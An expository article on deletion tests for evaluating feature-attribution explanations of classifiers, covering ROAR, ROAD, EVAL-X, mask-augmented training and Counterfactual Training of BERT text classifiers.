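# Training classifiers on randomly masked inputs to make feature-deletion tests reliable

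## Deletion tests and the problem of unfamiliar inputs

A deletion test checks an explanation of a machine-learning model's prediction. The tester removes the parts of the input that the explanation marks as important, runs the model again and measures how much the output changes. If the explanation identified what the model relied on, the output should change a lot. Researchers have compared explanation methods this way since at least 2015, on images and later on text. But a model trained only on whole inputs may react to an input with missing parts for reasons that have little to do with the information removed. One remedy is to include inputs with randomly removed parts in the training data.

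The models in question are mostly classifiers, which take an input, such as a photograph or a film review, and assign a probability to each of a fixed set of classes. The class with the highest probability is the classifier's prediction, and that probability is its confidence. Modern classifiers are neural networks with millions of learned parameters, and people can't read the reasons for a prediction directly from these parameters. An attribution method gives a limited explanation by scoring each input feature (a word, a pixel, a patch of pixels) by its importance to one prediction. The simplest methods compute a gradient, which measures how much the output would change if one pixel changed slightly. Others, such as the widely used LIME, switch parts of the input on and off many times and fit a simple model to the results. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) counted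 26 methods that simulate removing features, a count that excludes most gradient methods.

Users want a feature-attribution method to be faithful, that is, to give an accurate account of what the model relied on. There are no known correct answers to check this against. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) points out that if researchers already knew which features mattered to the model, they would not need to estimate it. Deletion tests are appealing because they need only the model and no human annotation.

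### From scores to a curve

In an example with invented numbers, a classifier labels the review "The acting in this film is superb" positive with confidence 0.95. An attribution method gives "superb" a score of 0.62, "acting" 0.15, "film" 0.05, and the other four words scores close to zero. The tester deletes a word by masking it, which means replacing it with an uninformative stand-in. For text this is often a special MASK token; for images it is a zero, a grey patch or random noise. The tester masks one word after another and records the confidence in "positive" each time, once starting from the most important word and once from the least important.

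| Words masked | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most important first | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Least important first | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Each row is a deletion curve. A good attribution method should make the first curve drop early and the second one late. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, turned the first curve into a single number, the area over it:

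area over the curve = 1/(L+1) × Σ [f(x₀) − f(xₖ)], summed over k = 0, …, L

Here f is the model's score for the class, x₀ the whole input, xₖ the input after k deletions, and L the number of deletions. The result is averaged over a dataset. The example sentence scores 0.38. Samek and colleagues also proposed measuring the gap between the two curves, which is 0.31 here. In their main experiment, they overwrote 9-by-9-pixel squares with random colours, a hundred squares per image, on 5,040 images from each of three datasets.

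Work on text more often uses a pair of measures that DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined for a benchmark of language tasks. Write r for the set of features that the explanation calls important, and f for the model's confidence in the class it originally predicted. Then:

comprehensiveness = f(whole input) − f(input without r)

sufficiency = f(whole input) − f(r alone)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because removing the important features should lower the model's confidence, and low sufficiency, because keeping only those features should preserve it. In the example, r = {"superb"} gives a comprehensiveness of 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35 and a sufficiency of 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. To avoid depending on one cut-off, DeYoung and colleagues averaged over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of tokens, and they reported random scores for comparison. On film reviews, LIME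 had a comprehensiveness of 0.187 and a sufficiency of 0.093, compared with 0.058 and 0.330 for random scores.

### What a drop in confidence means

All of this assumes that masking a word only removes that word. But suppose the labelled training reviews contained no MASK tokens, and the fitted parameters happen to push any text with a MASK token towards "negative". Masking "the" alone might then lower the confidence to 0.70, so most of the fall to 0.60 on masking "superb" would come from the MASK token rather than the loss of "superb". Such a masked input is out-of-distribution, meaning that it is unlike the training data, so training did not determine how the model responds to it.

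Hooker and colleagues gave the objection its standard form. When accuracy falls after deletion, the tester cannot tell whether the deleted features were informative or whether the model is failing on a kind of input it never trained on. They demonstrated the problem without an attribution method, by deleting pixels at random. ResNet-50, a common image network, was right 76.68% of the time on clean images from ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in a thousand classes. When a randomly chosen 90% of the pixels were replaced by a constant, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on images with 90% of the pixels missing reached 63.53% on such images. The loss of information can therefore explain only about 13 of the 76 points that the original network lost.

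A model's errors on masked images can be quite specific. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out patches of a photograph of a flatworm, choosing the most important patches, the least important ones, or patches at random. ResNet-50 got the class wrong every time, with answers such as "crossword puzzle" and "jigsaw puzzle", which resemble a picture full of black squares. They also ran a deletion test on the same network with four sets of LIME-style scores: its own, those of a twin trained from another random seed, those of a different architecture, and random ones. All four flipped predictions at about the same rate, so the test measured little about the network's own explanation, which it could not distinguish from noise.

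In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) tested eleven stand-ins for deleted features on ImageNet classifiers and found that the choice changed how attribution methods ranked under deletion. Part of this instability doesn't come from unfamiliar inputs, since they proved that it occurs even for a linear model. Setting a feature to zero changes a linear model's output by the feature's weight times its value, which favours methods that rank features by that product. Adding random noise to the feature changes the output by an amount that depends only on the weight, which favours plain gradients. For deep networks, they found a trade-off: the stand-ins that removed the most information pushed images furthest from the training data. Entirely blank images didn't help either, because the network still confidently predicted some class for most of them.

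Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, disagree with the objection as Hooker and colleagues put it. They hold that with a single trained model there is no ambiguity about what lowered its confidence, though they too want the masked inputs brought into distribution. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) still cites the original objection that a drop after deletion mixes importance with distribution shift.

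### Remove and Retrain

As a remedy, Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining the model after the deletion. They named this method ROAR, for Remove and Retrain.

1. Train a classifier on the original images.
2. Run the attribution method on every image in the training set and the test set, and rank the pixels of each image.
3. Replace the top-ranked share of pixels (10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent) with the average colour, in both sets.
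4. Train a new classifier from random initial parameters on the modified training set.
5. Measure its accuracy on the modified test set. Repeat the training five times and take the average.

The new classifier was trained on images with grey holes, so the holes are no longer unfamiliar, and a fall in accuracy should reflect missing information. A better attribution method causes a larger fall. The controls were random rankings and a Sobel filter, which marks edges; neither depends on the model.

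The retraining experiments covered three image datasets and 18 variants of attribution methods. Three popular methods (plain gradients, Guided Backprop and Integrated Gradients) did no better than the random ranking at any share of deleted pixels, and mostly did worse. Without retraining, the same three had appeared to work. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, didn't help. The related methods SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the gradients before averaging, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did help, by a wide margin.

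If ROAR measures faithfulness, this is a damning result for methods in wide use. There are two reasons to doubt that it does.

### Leakage through the mask

ROAR masks the pixels that an attribution method marks as important, then trains a new classifier on the masked images. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, noticed that the position of the masked pixels can reveal the class. Suppose the two classes are "object on the left" and "object on the right". A sensible attribution method marks the object, so ROAR greys out the left side in one class and the right side in the other. The new classifier can then tell the class from the position of the grey area. Its accuracy stays high, so the attribution method gets a bad score even though it found the object.

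They stated this in terms of mutual information, written I, which measures how much one variable tells about another. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the image after deletion. Then:

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side governs the accuracy that retraining can reach. The first term on the right is the class information in the surviving pixels, which is what a tester wants to know. The second is the class information in the mask alone. The third offsets the second, but it shrinks to zero when the mask can be recovered from the image. With a constant fill colour, the mask can nearly always be recovered, and a small network picked out the filled pixels almost without error.

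The leak is large in practice. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Rong and colleagues trained a classifier on the masks alone, without any pixel values. With masks from one variant of Integrated Gradients, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a classifier given the full images. Retraining on such images therefore barely tests the surviving pixels. The leak also helps explain an inconsistency in the rankings. Deleting the most important pixels first and deleting the least important first should favour roughly the same methods, but the two orders produced rankings of eight methods with a correlation of −0.01.

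Their fix, ROAD (Remove and Debias), fills each hole with a weighted average of the neighbouring pixels plus a little noise, so the mask is hard to detect. The correlation rose to 0.61 with retraining and 0.58 without, and they concluded that evaluators can skip retraining.

### A different model for every method

The other doubt concerns what ROAR evaluates. The classifier in step 4 differs from the one that produced the explanations, and each attribution method gets its own set of new classifiers. *EvalAttAI* (2023) objects that ROAR therefore no longer judges an explanation against the parameters it was meant to explain. *GANMEX* (2020) says the ROAR score indicates key features in the dataset more than in a particular model. Hooker and colleagues conceded that the classifiers differ but argued that if accuracy drops, the deleted pixels were very likely informative to the original model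 too.

However, ROAR can also make a faithful attribution method look useless. Suppose every photograph of a horse carries a photographer's watermark, and the original classifier relies on the watermark and ignores the horse. A faithful method marks the watermark. ROAR deletes it, but the new classifier learns to recognise horses, so accuracy stays high and the method scores badly. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that an attribution reflects what the model learned, which need not match what is useful in the data, while retraining fits whatever useful information is left. Features that count against the predicted class are another source of this remaining information. Redundancy was a known limitation from the start, and Recursive ROAR, a later variant for text, recomputes the attribution scores after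 each round of deletion to deal with it.

The artificial example that Hooker and colleagues used to validate ROAR can also be read as evidence against it. They generated data with 16 features, only 4 of which carried the label, and ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 useless ones on top. Without retraining, a linear model lost accuracy quickly as features were removed, so the bad ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 were gone. They concluded that ROAR gave the right answer, and it does identify which features carry the label. But all 16 features share a noise term, and a least-squares fit will generally put weight on the 12 because they help to cancel it, so the fitted model does rely on them. ROAR misses this reliance because it measures the information in the data.

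A deletion method can also get a better ROAR score without using any more information about the model. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) deleted half the pixels of bird photographs at random and got 71% accuracy after retraining, but got 28% when they deleted one random rectangle of the same area. Blurring an attribution map adds no information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tend to delete whole objects, while the weaker methods scatter their deletions, so the shape of the deleted regions may explain some of the lead these two methods had in the original experiment.

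### Masks drawn at random

Some researchers leave the model unchanged and fill the gap with realistic content. *Faithfulness Under the Distribution* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), for example, does this with image-generating diffusion models. The other approach trains on masked inputs, as ROAR does, but chooses the masks at random instead of basing them on the explanation. The tester trains or fine-tunes one model on these masked inputs, usually mixed with whole inputs, and then uses it to score every attribution method. This is mask-augmented training, and the resulting model is called mask-trained to distinguish it from a standard model, which has trained only on whole inputs.

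Random masks have the same distribution for every class, so I(C; M) is zero during training and the model cannot learn to predict the class from the mask's shape. At test time the explanation determines the mask, whose shape can still reveal the class, but the model has not learned to use that information. All attribution methods are also tested on a model with the same parameters. Training takes little computation compared with ROAR because it doesn't require explanations for the whole training set, which for some methods take hundreds or thousands of model runs per input.

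Jain and colleagues tried a simple version, retraining ResNet-50 with half the patches of each image removed at random. The retrained network's predictions stayed the same for much longer as patches were removed. Whether this retraining is needed depends on the architecture. A vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches and can skip missing ones, behaved much the same with or without it. As Hase and colleagues note, a model that already handles masked inputs can also be used to evaluate the explanation of a single prediction, whereas ROAR can only be used to evaluate a large set of explanations at once.

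## What random masking teaches a model, and the EVAL-X evaluator

Unlike ordinary training, mask-augmented training determines how a model responds to masked inputs. In the ideal case, a short formula gives this response. The formula also shows what a deletion test measures on a mask-trained model.

### What the ideal model outputs

Each training step takes an input x with its true label y and draws a mask m at random. The mask leaves some features visible, written x_S, and hides the rest. The model f receives x_S and assigns a probability f(y | x_S) to the true label. The step then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce −log f(y | x_S), the cross-entropy loss, which is the usual loss for training classifiers.

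If the draw of m does not depend on x or y, the average loss is a weighted sum with one term per mask:

average loss = Σₘ p(m) × E[−log f(y | x_S)]

The average E runs over the same data for every mask, so each term is a prediction problem of its own: predict y from this particular set of features. A flexible enough model can solve all of these problems at once, and Covert and colleagues prove that the solution is

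f(y | x_S) = p(y | x_S)

The ideal model's confidence in a label is the share of that label among all inputs with the same visible features. Suppose that 90% of the reviews matching "The acting in this film is ___" are positive. A model that gives "positive" the probability q on this fragment has an average loss of −0.9 log q − 0.1 log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.9. How often each mask comes up doesn't change the ideal model, as long as every mask has a nonzero probability. When the mask hides nothing, the target is the same as in ordinary training.

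The proof holds only if the model can tell a masked feature from a real one with the same value. This matters for images of handwritten digits, where most pixels are already zero. One option is to replace masked features with a value that never occurs in the data. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) instead proposes filling in zeros and giving the network the mask as extra input.

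The masks must also be independent of the data. Suppose an explanation method picks the masks during training, and it shows only the top-left pixel of every cat picture and only the bottom-right pixel of every dog picture. The best output becomes p(y | x_S, M = m), the share of label y among inputs with the same visible pixels and the same mask. For the top-left mask, that is 100% cat whatever the pixel's colour, because only cat pictures received that mask. Covert and colleagues identify this flaw in INVASE, an explanation method that trains its classifier on masks chosen to suit each input.

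A model trained on random masks doesn't have the flaw. When only the top-left pixel is visible, the model's ideal output is the share of cats among all pictures with that colour there, even if the mask comes from an explanation at test time.

### An example with two features

In this illustration, the label y always equals a feature x₁, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A second feature, x₂, agrees with x₁ 90% of the time. A standard model can classify perfectly from x₁ alone, and we assume it does. The table gives the confidence in the correct class for the input (1, 1).

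| Visible features | Standard model | Ideal mask-trained model | Drop for the mask-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 1 | – |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x₂ only | arbitrary | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| neither | arbitrary | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A classifier can give arbitrary outputs on texts with deleted words while its predictions on whole texts stay the same. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) took a film-review classifier and added a detector that recognises whether a text is a whole review, an explanation on its own, or what remains after the explanation is deleted. For the remainders, the modified classifier reports zero confidence in the class originally predicted. This raised the comprehensiveness of one set of explanations from 0.18 to 0.89, and that of random explanations from 0.01 to 0.65. Predictions and explanations for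 whole reviews did not change.

The ideal mask-trained model has no such freedom, but its scores are easy to misread. It gives the same outputs as the standard model on whole inputs, and the standard model uses only x₁. Yet hiding x₁ lowers the mask-trained model's confidence by only 0.1, because x₂ supplies most of the same information. If x₂ always agreed with x₁, hiding x₁ would not lower the confidence at all. On the input (1, 0), where x₂ disagrees with x₁, hiding x₁ lowers it from 1 to 0.1. The standard model relies on x₁ equally in all three cases.

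Feature x₂ can also get credit, even though the standard model ignores it. Keeping x₂ alone on (1, 1) preserves a confidence of 0.9, which gives a good sufficiency score of 0.1. Many attribution methods estimate Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over every order of adding the features. Computed from the ideal mask-trained model, these values are 0.3 for x₁ and 0.2 for x₂.

So the deletion score now measures the information about the label that the rest of the input cannot replace. This can differ a lot from the model's reliance on a feature when features carry overlapping information, as neighbouring pixels do and words in a review often do. Covert and colleagues accept that a feature may look important even if the model makes no functional use of it. They consider such scores useful for finding the hidden influence of a sensitive attribute, but suggest other ways of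 removing features to users who want to know how the model computes its predictions.

Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, met the same distinction on ImageNet photographs. They trained a network to mark the important regions of an image, either against one fixed classifier or against classifiers that kept training on the masked images. Training the classifiers along with it gave maps that located objects slightly better, with an error of 33.2% compared with 35.7% for the best version of each. But they warned that such maps show the regions that any classifier might use, and may be inadequate for interpreting a particular one. (Their masks came from the network and not from chance, so the formula above doesn't strictly apply.)

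### Explainers that encode the label

LIME runs the model many times to explain each prediction. A faster approach is to train a second network, an explainer, that picks out the important features in one pass. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a taxonomy from July 2026, notes that the explainer is then another model whose validity someone has to check.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) showed how badly this can go wrong in methods such as L2X and INVASE, which train two networks together, a selector and a predictor. The selector receives the whole input and chooses a few features. The predictor receives only those features and predicts the label. Training rewards accurate predictions and either penalises or limits the number of features selected.

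The selector has access to the whole input, which is a problem because it can classify the input itself and signal the class through the positions of the features it chooses. For example, it can choose one particular pixel for every "3" and another for every "7". The predictor learns this code and doesn't need the pixel's value. Jethani and colleagues proved that if the input determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution under a penalty on the number of features selects at most one feature. A digit image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 positions for a single chosen pixel, more than enough to encode ten classes. Two pixels can be chosen in 306,936 ways, enough to encode finely graded probabilities when the label is uncertain.

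They also found a less obvious failure, in which a jointly trained selector omits features that only determine which other features matter. Their medical example is troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. In a patient with chest pain, an abnormal troponin value means that heart imaging is the best guide to the risk of death, while a normal value may make a chest X-ray more informative. The selector can choose the heart imaging when troponin is abnormal and the X-ray when it is normal. The predictor can then infer the troponin result from the selector's choice, so the explanation can leave troponin out.

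ROAR can't expose either problem, because its retrained classifier can learn the code just as the original predictor did.

### How EVAL-X works and what it detected

Jethani and colleagues' remedy was EVAL-X, an evaluator model trained separately from any explainer.

1. Take a batch of training inputs with their true labels.
2. Hide each feature of each input with probability 0.5, independently of everything else.
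3. Update the evaluator to predict the true labels from the visible features, using cross-entropy loss. Repeat until training converges.
4. Give the trained evaluator only the features that an explainer selected on the test inputs, and measure its accuracy.

By the argument above, the ideal EVAL-X outputs p(y | x_S), so the positions of the selected features add nothing to its accuracy. Jethani and colleagues also built an explainer, REAL-X, on the same principle. They trained its predictor on random masks, and its selector must choose features that are informative to that predictor. Their control, BASE-X, used the same optimisation procedure but trained the predictor and selector jointly.

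The clearest results came from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. A model given every pixel reached 97.8% accuracy. Jethani and colleagues tuned each explainer to select as few pixels as possible while keeping its own predictor within 5% of that accuracy.

| Explainer | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
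| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X reached 96.0% accuracy with a single pixel per image. Its 11.4% accuracy under EVAL-X is no better than always answering "1", the most common digit in the test set. BASE-X selected few or no pixels for the digits 1 and 7, so a nearly empty image encoded those labels.

Some of these numbers are less reliable than others. Hiding each of 784 pixels with probability 0.5 leaves between 350 and 434 visible in well over 99% of draws, so EVAL-X practically never trained on an image with one visible pixel, and such an image is out-of-distribution even for EVAL-X. This hardly matters for L2X, because one pixel that is usually black or white isn't enough to distinguish ten digits under any evaluator. The INVASE result is harder to interpret. Jethani and colleagues observed that INVASE selected much the same pixels for every digit. If so, the selection can't reveal the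 digit, the 93.1% must come from the pixel values, and part of the fall to 50.3% may be because EVAL-X trained on too few sparse images. Covert and colleagues avoid this problem by first drawing the number of visible features uniformly, and then drawing which ones.

The second image experiment used 5,600 chest X-rays, about half of them showing an enlarged heart. L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% with its own predictor to 54.0% under EVAL-X, and BASE-X's fell from 74.3% to 51.7%, which is close to guessing. REAL-X again did better, but its selector trains against a predictor with the same objective as EVAL-X, which gives it an advantage. Two radiologists provided more independent evidence by ranking the four methods' explanations of 50 X-rays by whether the selected regions were enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X had the best average rank at 1.08, followed by BASE-X at 2.29, INVASE at 2.85 and L2X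 at 3.57.

EVAL-X was much less sensitive to an explainer leaving out a feature like troponin. Jethani and colleagues tested this on three artificial datasets with eleven features each, where one feature determined which formula generated the label. REAL-X always selected this feature, while the other explainers selected it between 24% and 62% of the time. On the first dataset, L2X left it out in three out of four cases, but EVAL-X's accuracy was 68.4% on L2X's selections and 68.6% on REAL-X's.

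Eleven features allow only 2,048 subsets, so Jethani and colleagues could also train a separate model for every subset of these datasets' features and compare those models with EVAL-X. They compared AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one. EVAL-X's AUROC was lower than the separate models' by 0.011 to 0.027 on the first dataset and by at most 0.005 on the other two. The ordering of the explainers was nearly the same, with only L2X and INVASE changing places on the first dataset, though the paper describes it as preserved. One network therefore approximated 2,048 models well, but an image would have far more possible masks.

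Hsia and colleagues then showed that explainers can encode the label without EVAL-X detecting it, by constructing two simple encoding schemes that work with any model and get optimal EVAL-X scores. Random masking removes only the information in which positions were selected, so an explainer can still encode the label in the values of the selected features. For instance, it could classify a mixed review as positive and then select "superb" while leaving out "dull" and "overlong". EVAL-X would also predict a positive review, because it treats "superb" as if it had been left visible by chance. A low EVAL-X score on inputs like those it was trained on is good evidence that the selected features don't support the label, but a high score is weaker evidence that the explanation is honest.

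### True labels or the original model's outputs

EVAL-X learns from true labels, so the model that needs explaining plays no part in its training. The alternative is to train the evaluator to reproduce the original model's output on the whole input when given only the masked version. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, trained such a copy, g, of an original model f by minimising the squared error [f(x) − g(x_S)]². The ideal copy is

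g(x_S) = E[f(x) | x_S]

This is the original model's average output over all inputs with the same visible features. The copy can get close to that average. On a survey of drug use with ten yes-or-no features, the lowest possible error was 0.0436, and Frye and colleagues' copy reached 0.0441. Filling the gaps with values from other respondents, a common way of computing Shapley values, gave an error of 0.0634.

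The two targets lead to the same evaluator if the original model outputs the true probabilities p(y | x). They differ when it makes mistakes. Suppose the original model in the two-feature example uses only x₂, so it is right 90% of the time. On the input (1, 1), the confidence of an evaluator trained on true labels falls by 0.1 when x₁ is hidden and does not change when x₂ is hidden. The copy's confidence does not change when x₁ is hidden and falls by 0.1 when x₂ is hidden, which better reflects the model's use of x₂. On (1, 0), the original model wrongly predicts 0. The label-trained evaluator has no confidence in class 0 even when it sees the whole input, so a deletion test cannot measure any drop. The copy's confidence in class 0 falls from 1 to 0.1 when x₂ is hidden.

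Copying therefore makes the test more specific to the model, but each model then needs its own evaluator. The test still doesn't measure which features the model relies on, because the copy depends on the original only through its outputs on real data. Two models that always agree on real data have the same ideal copy, even if one uses x₁ and the other uses a perfect duplicate of x₁.

Frye and colleagues regard this as an advantage. They trained a network on US census data to predict whether a person earned over $50,000, then fine-tuned it with a penalty for changing its output when they switched the person's recorded sex. The two networks made the same prediction for 98.5% of people. Ordinary Shapley values, which combine features of unrelated people, gave sex an importance of zero in the second network. Shapley values based on realistic combinations explained both networks similarly. These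 values are the useful ones for an auditor looking for bias, because the second network can treat men and women differently without using the recorded sex. The zero more accurately describes what that network computes from its inputs.

Covert and colleagues compared both kinds of evaluator in a deletion test on 100 MNIST digits. They removed the most important pixels first and measured the average loss, so a higher loss means a better explanation. The explanations below are all Shapley values and differ only in how the attribution method itself removed pixels.

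| Removal used by the explanation | Original model, pixels set to zero | Evaluator copying the original | Evaluator trained on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels set to zero | 10.29 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| Values from other images | 6.80 | 1.45 | 1.78 |
| Copy of the original model | 4.44 | 3.15 | 3.73 |

The ranking reverses between the first column and the other two. Explanations do best when the test removes features the same way they do. Whether the evaluator was trained to copy the original model or to predict the true labels made little difference here, as expected on an easy task where a good classifier comes close to the true probabilities. Covert and colleagues nevertheless interpret the last column as measuring information content rather than faithfulness to the original model. Researchers still disagree about whether a separate evaluator can reflect the model it stands in for.

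The same alignment affects the evaluation in *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021), which introduced a network that estimates Shapley values in a single pass. It computes them from a masked copy of the original model. The copy's training loss measures the difference between probability distributions and has the same optimum as Frye and colleagues' squared error. For the deletion test, Jethani and colleagues adapted EVAL-X by training a second copy on uniformly random masks. They recorded how often its prediction matched the original model's as they removed the most important regions of 1,000 images. On CIFAR-10, the area under the resulting curve, where lower is better, was 0.42 for FastSHAP, 0.52 for the gradient-based method GradCAM and 0.70 for SmoothGrad. KernelSHAP, a slower Shapley method, improved from 0.64 to 0.54 with no change except switching from zeroed pixels to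 the masked copy. The same effect may explain part of FastSHAP's lead over GradCAM.

*A dynamic risk score for early prediction of cardiogenic shock* (2023) later used this approach in medicine, applying FastSHAP to 70 clinical features with a surrogate model trained with each feature masked half the time. Other work still avoids an extra evaluator. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) fills the deleted pixels with generated content, leaves the classifier unchanged, and judges a deletion test by how clearly it separates attribution methods from random deletion. By that criterion, its test did better overall than tests using the usual pixel replacements, but for a vision transformer its results were similar to those from blurring the pixels or filling in an average colour.

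## Counterfactual Training of BERT text classifiers

Hase and colleagues trained the classifier itself on masked text, rather than a separate evaluator like EVAL-X, so that the tester can run the deletion test on the network that makes the predictions. They call this Counterfactual Training because they use "counterfactual" to mean an input with some of its tokens (words or pieces of words) removed. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) describes an unrelated method, which teaches models to give plausible and actionable explanations. The main experiments used BERT-Base, the smaller version of a language model that Google released in 2018. In pretraining, BERT learns to guess words hidden behind MASK tokens. Fine-tuning, a further round of training on labelled examples, turns it into a classifier.

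### Social misalignment

Hooker and colleagues object that the cause of a fall after deletion is ambiguous, but Hase and colleagues consider this objection too weak. A trained model has fixed parameters, and the masked input differs from the whole one only in the replaced tokens, so replacing those tokens caused the entire fall. This holds even if a model familiar with masked inputs would have kept its prediction, because that model would have different parameters and so be a different model.

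Hase and colleagues object that ordinary training never adjusts a model's response to masked inputs, so this response depends on the random seed and on what they call the model prior. The seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting values of new parameters and the order of the examples. The prior reflects the designer's choice of model, including its pretraining. Someone who reads an explanation expects to learn what the model has learned to treat as evidence for its decision, and doesn't expect the answer to depend on a random number. Hase and colleagues call this mismatch social misalignment.

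They took the idea from *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which studies text classifiers made of a selector and a predictor, like L2X. The selector can determine the class from one passage and then pass on a different passage that leads the predictor to the same class. Readers take the highlighted passage as the reason for the decision, although the system selected it after determining the class. Most researchers would still call the selected words a faithful explanation, since the predictor receives nothing else. The positions of the highlighted words can also encode the class, as L2X's pixels did. On film reviews, a classifier given only these positions could predict one system's decision 69% of the time, against 50% by chance. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that this doesn't prove the system used the positions.

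Whether a deletion score is misaligned in this sense depends on what its reader wants to know. The argument applies to readers who want to know what the model learned from its data. Hase and colleagues assume that most people want this, which is plausible, but they didn't test the assumption on users. An engineer whose classifier will receive damaged text may instead want to know how it reacts to gaps, and for that purpose the standard model's odd responses are the right thing to measure.

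### A classifier of single words

Their example is a BERT classifier trained on a sentiment dictionary, where each input is a single word, such as "good" (positive) or "gross" (negative). An explanation of the prediction for "good" can only point to "good". To compute the explanation's comprehensiveness, the tester replaces the word with a MASK token. But the dictionary contains no MASK token, so the labelled data doesn't determine the classifier's confidence on the masked input.

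Suppose that two seeds produce networks that both classify "good" as positive with confidence 0.98. Given only a MASK token, the first classifies it as positive with confidence 0.90 and the second with 0.15. The comprehensiveness is therefore 0.98 − 0.90 = 0.08 for the first network and 0.98 − 0.15 = 0.83 for the second, even though they may classify every word in the dictionary identically. The sufficiency of an explanation that keeps no words has the same value, so it is equally arbitrary. If training includes masked words, the data rather than the seed determine the response to MASK. In a dictionary with 45% positive words, the ideal confidence for a lone MASK token is 0.45, and the comprehensiveness is 0.53.

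Sentence classifiers can behave just as strangely. In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) describe a film-review classifier that labelled "The beautiful images and solemn words" positive with 99.1% confidence. They replaced the most important words one at a time with a token that stands for unknown words. Confidence fell to 71.7% after they replaced "beautiful", "images" and "solemn", but rose again as they replaced more words, reaching 94.8% when only "words" remained.

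Crothers and colleagues also compared BERT with RoBERTa, a variant with a different pretraining procedure, on a dataset of toxic Wikipedia comments. The two classified about equally well, with macro F1 scores of 90.3 and 90.7. But when the tester masked words in order of importance, BERT's prediction stayed the same throughout for only 9% of the comments, compared with 86% for RoBERTa. About 91% of the comments are harmless, and deleting words from a harmless comment rarely makes it toxic. RoBERTa's behaviour is therefore arguably better, but a deletion test counts an unchanged prediction as a failure of the explanation.

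### The training procedure

Counterfactual Training changes only the batches that the classifier trains on:

1. Take a batch of labelled texts.
2. Copy each text, and choose at random which tokens of the copy to keep: 5, 10, 20 or 50% of them.
3. Remove the other tokens in the same way as the later explanations and tests will remove them.
4. Give each masked copy the label of the original text, and add the copies to the batch, which doubles its size.
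5. Update the classifier on the whole and masked texts with equal weight.

Many masked copies no longer contain the evidence for their label. For example, a copy of "The acting in this film is superb" might keep only "film". Such copies are included intentionally, to train the classifier to give low-confidence predictions on these fragments.

According to Hase and colleagues, the masked copies used in training would ideally be the same ones the model receives when someone explains its predictions. But a single explanation can take over a thousand passes through the network, which is too slow to repeat for every training example. They therefore used random masks as an approximation and cited the theory behind EVAL-X in support. Vafa and colleagues proposed similar training for language models at about the same time.

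Besides taking less compute, random masks avoid a problem with masks that depend on the input, which can reveal its class. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Explanation-based Counterfactual Retraining(XCR)*, took up the argument about social misalignment but retrained image classifiers on patches chosen by a selector network from the same family as L2X. They trained the selector on the true labels because they considered extracting useful features more important than explaining an existing model. Their method may well make classifiers more robust, as they intended, but it lacks the protection random masks give against leaking the class through the mask.

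The classifier trains on texts with either 100% or at most 50% of the tokens visible. A comprehensiveness test that removes 10% of the tokens leaves 90% visible, so the classifier has to interpolate. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) note in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* that Hase and colleagues used fixed amounts of masking and did not check statistically whether the masked test inputs were in-distribution.

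### Five ways to remove a token

A text classifier offers more options for removing a feature than an image classifier does. Hase and colleagues compared five.

| Removal method | What happens to "acting" in "The acting in this film is superb" |
|---|---|
| MASK token | A MASK token takes its place. |
| Zero vector | The numbers that represent the word inside the network all become zero. |
| Attention mask | The word keeps its position, but the network ignores it when processing the other words. |
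| Slice out | The word disappears and the later words move up. |
| Marginalisation | A language model suggests replacements, such as "music" or "plot", and the tester averages the classifier's outputs over them. |

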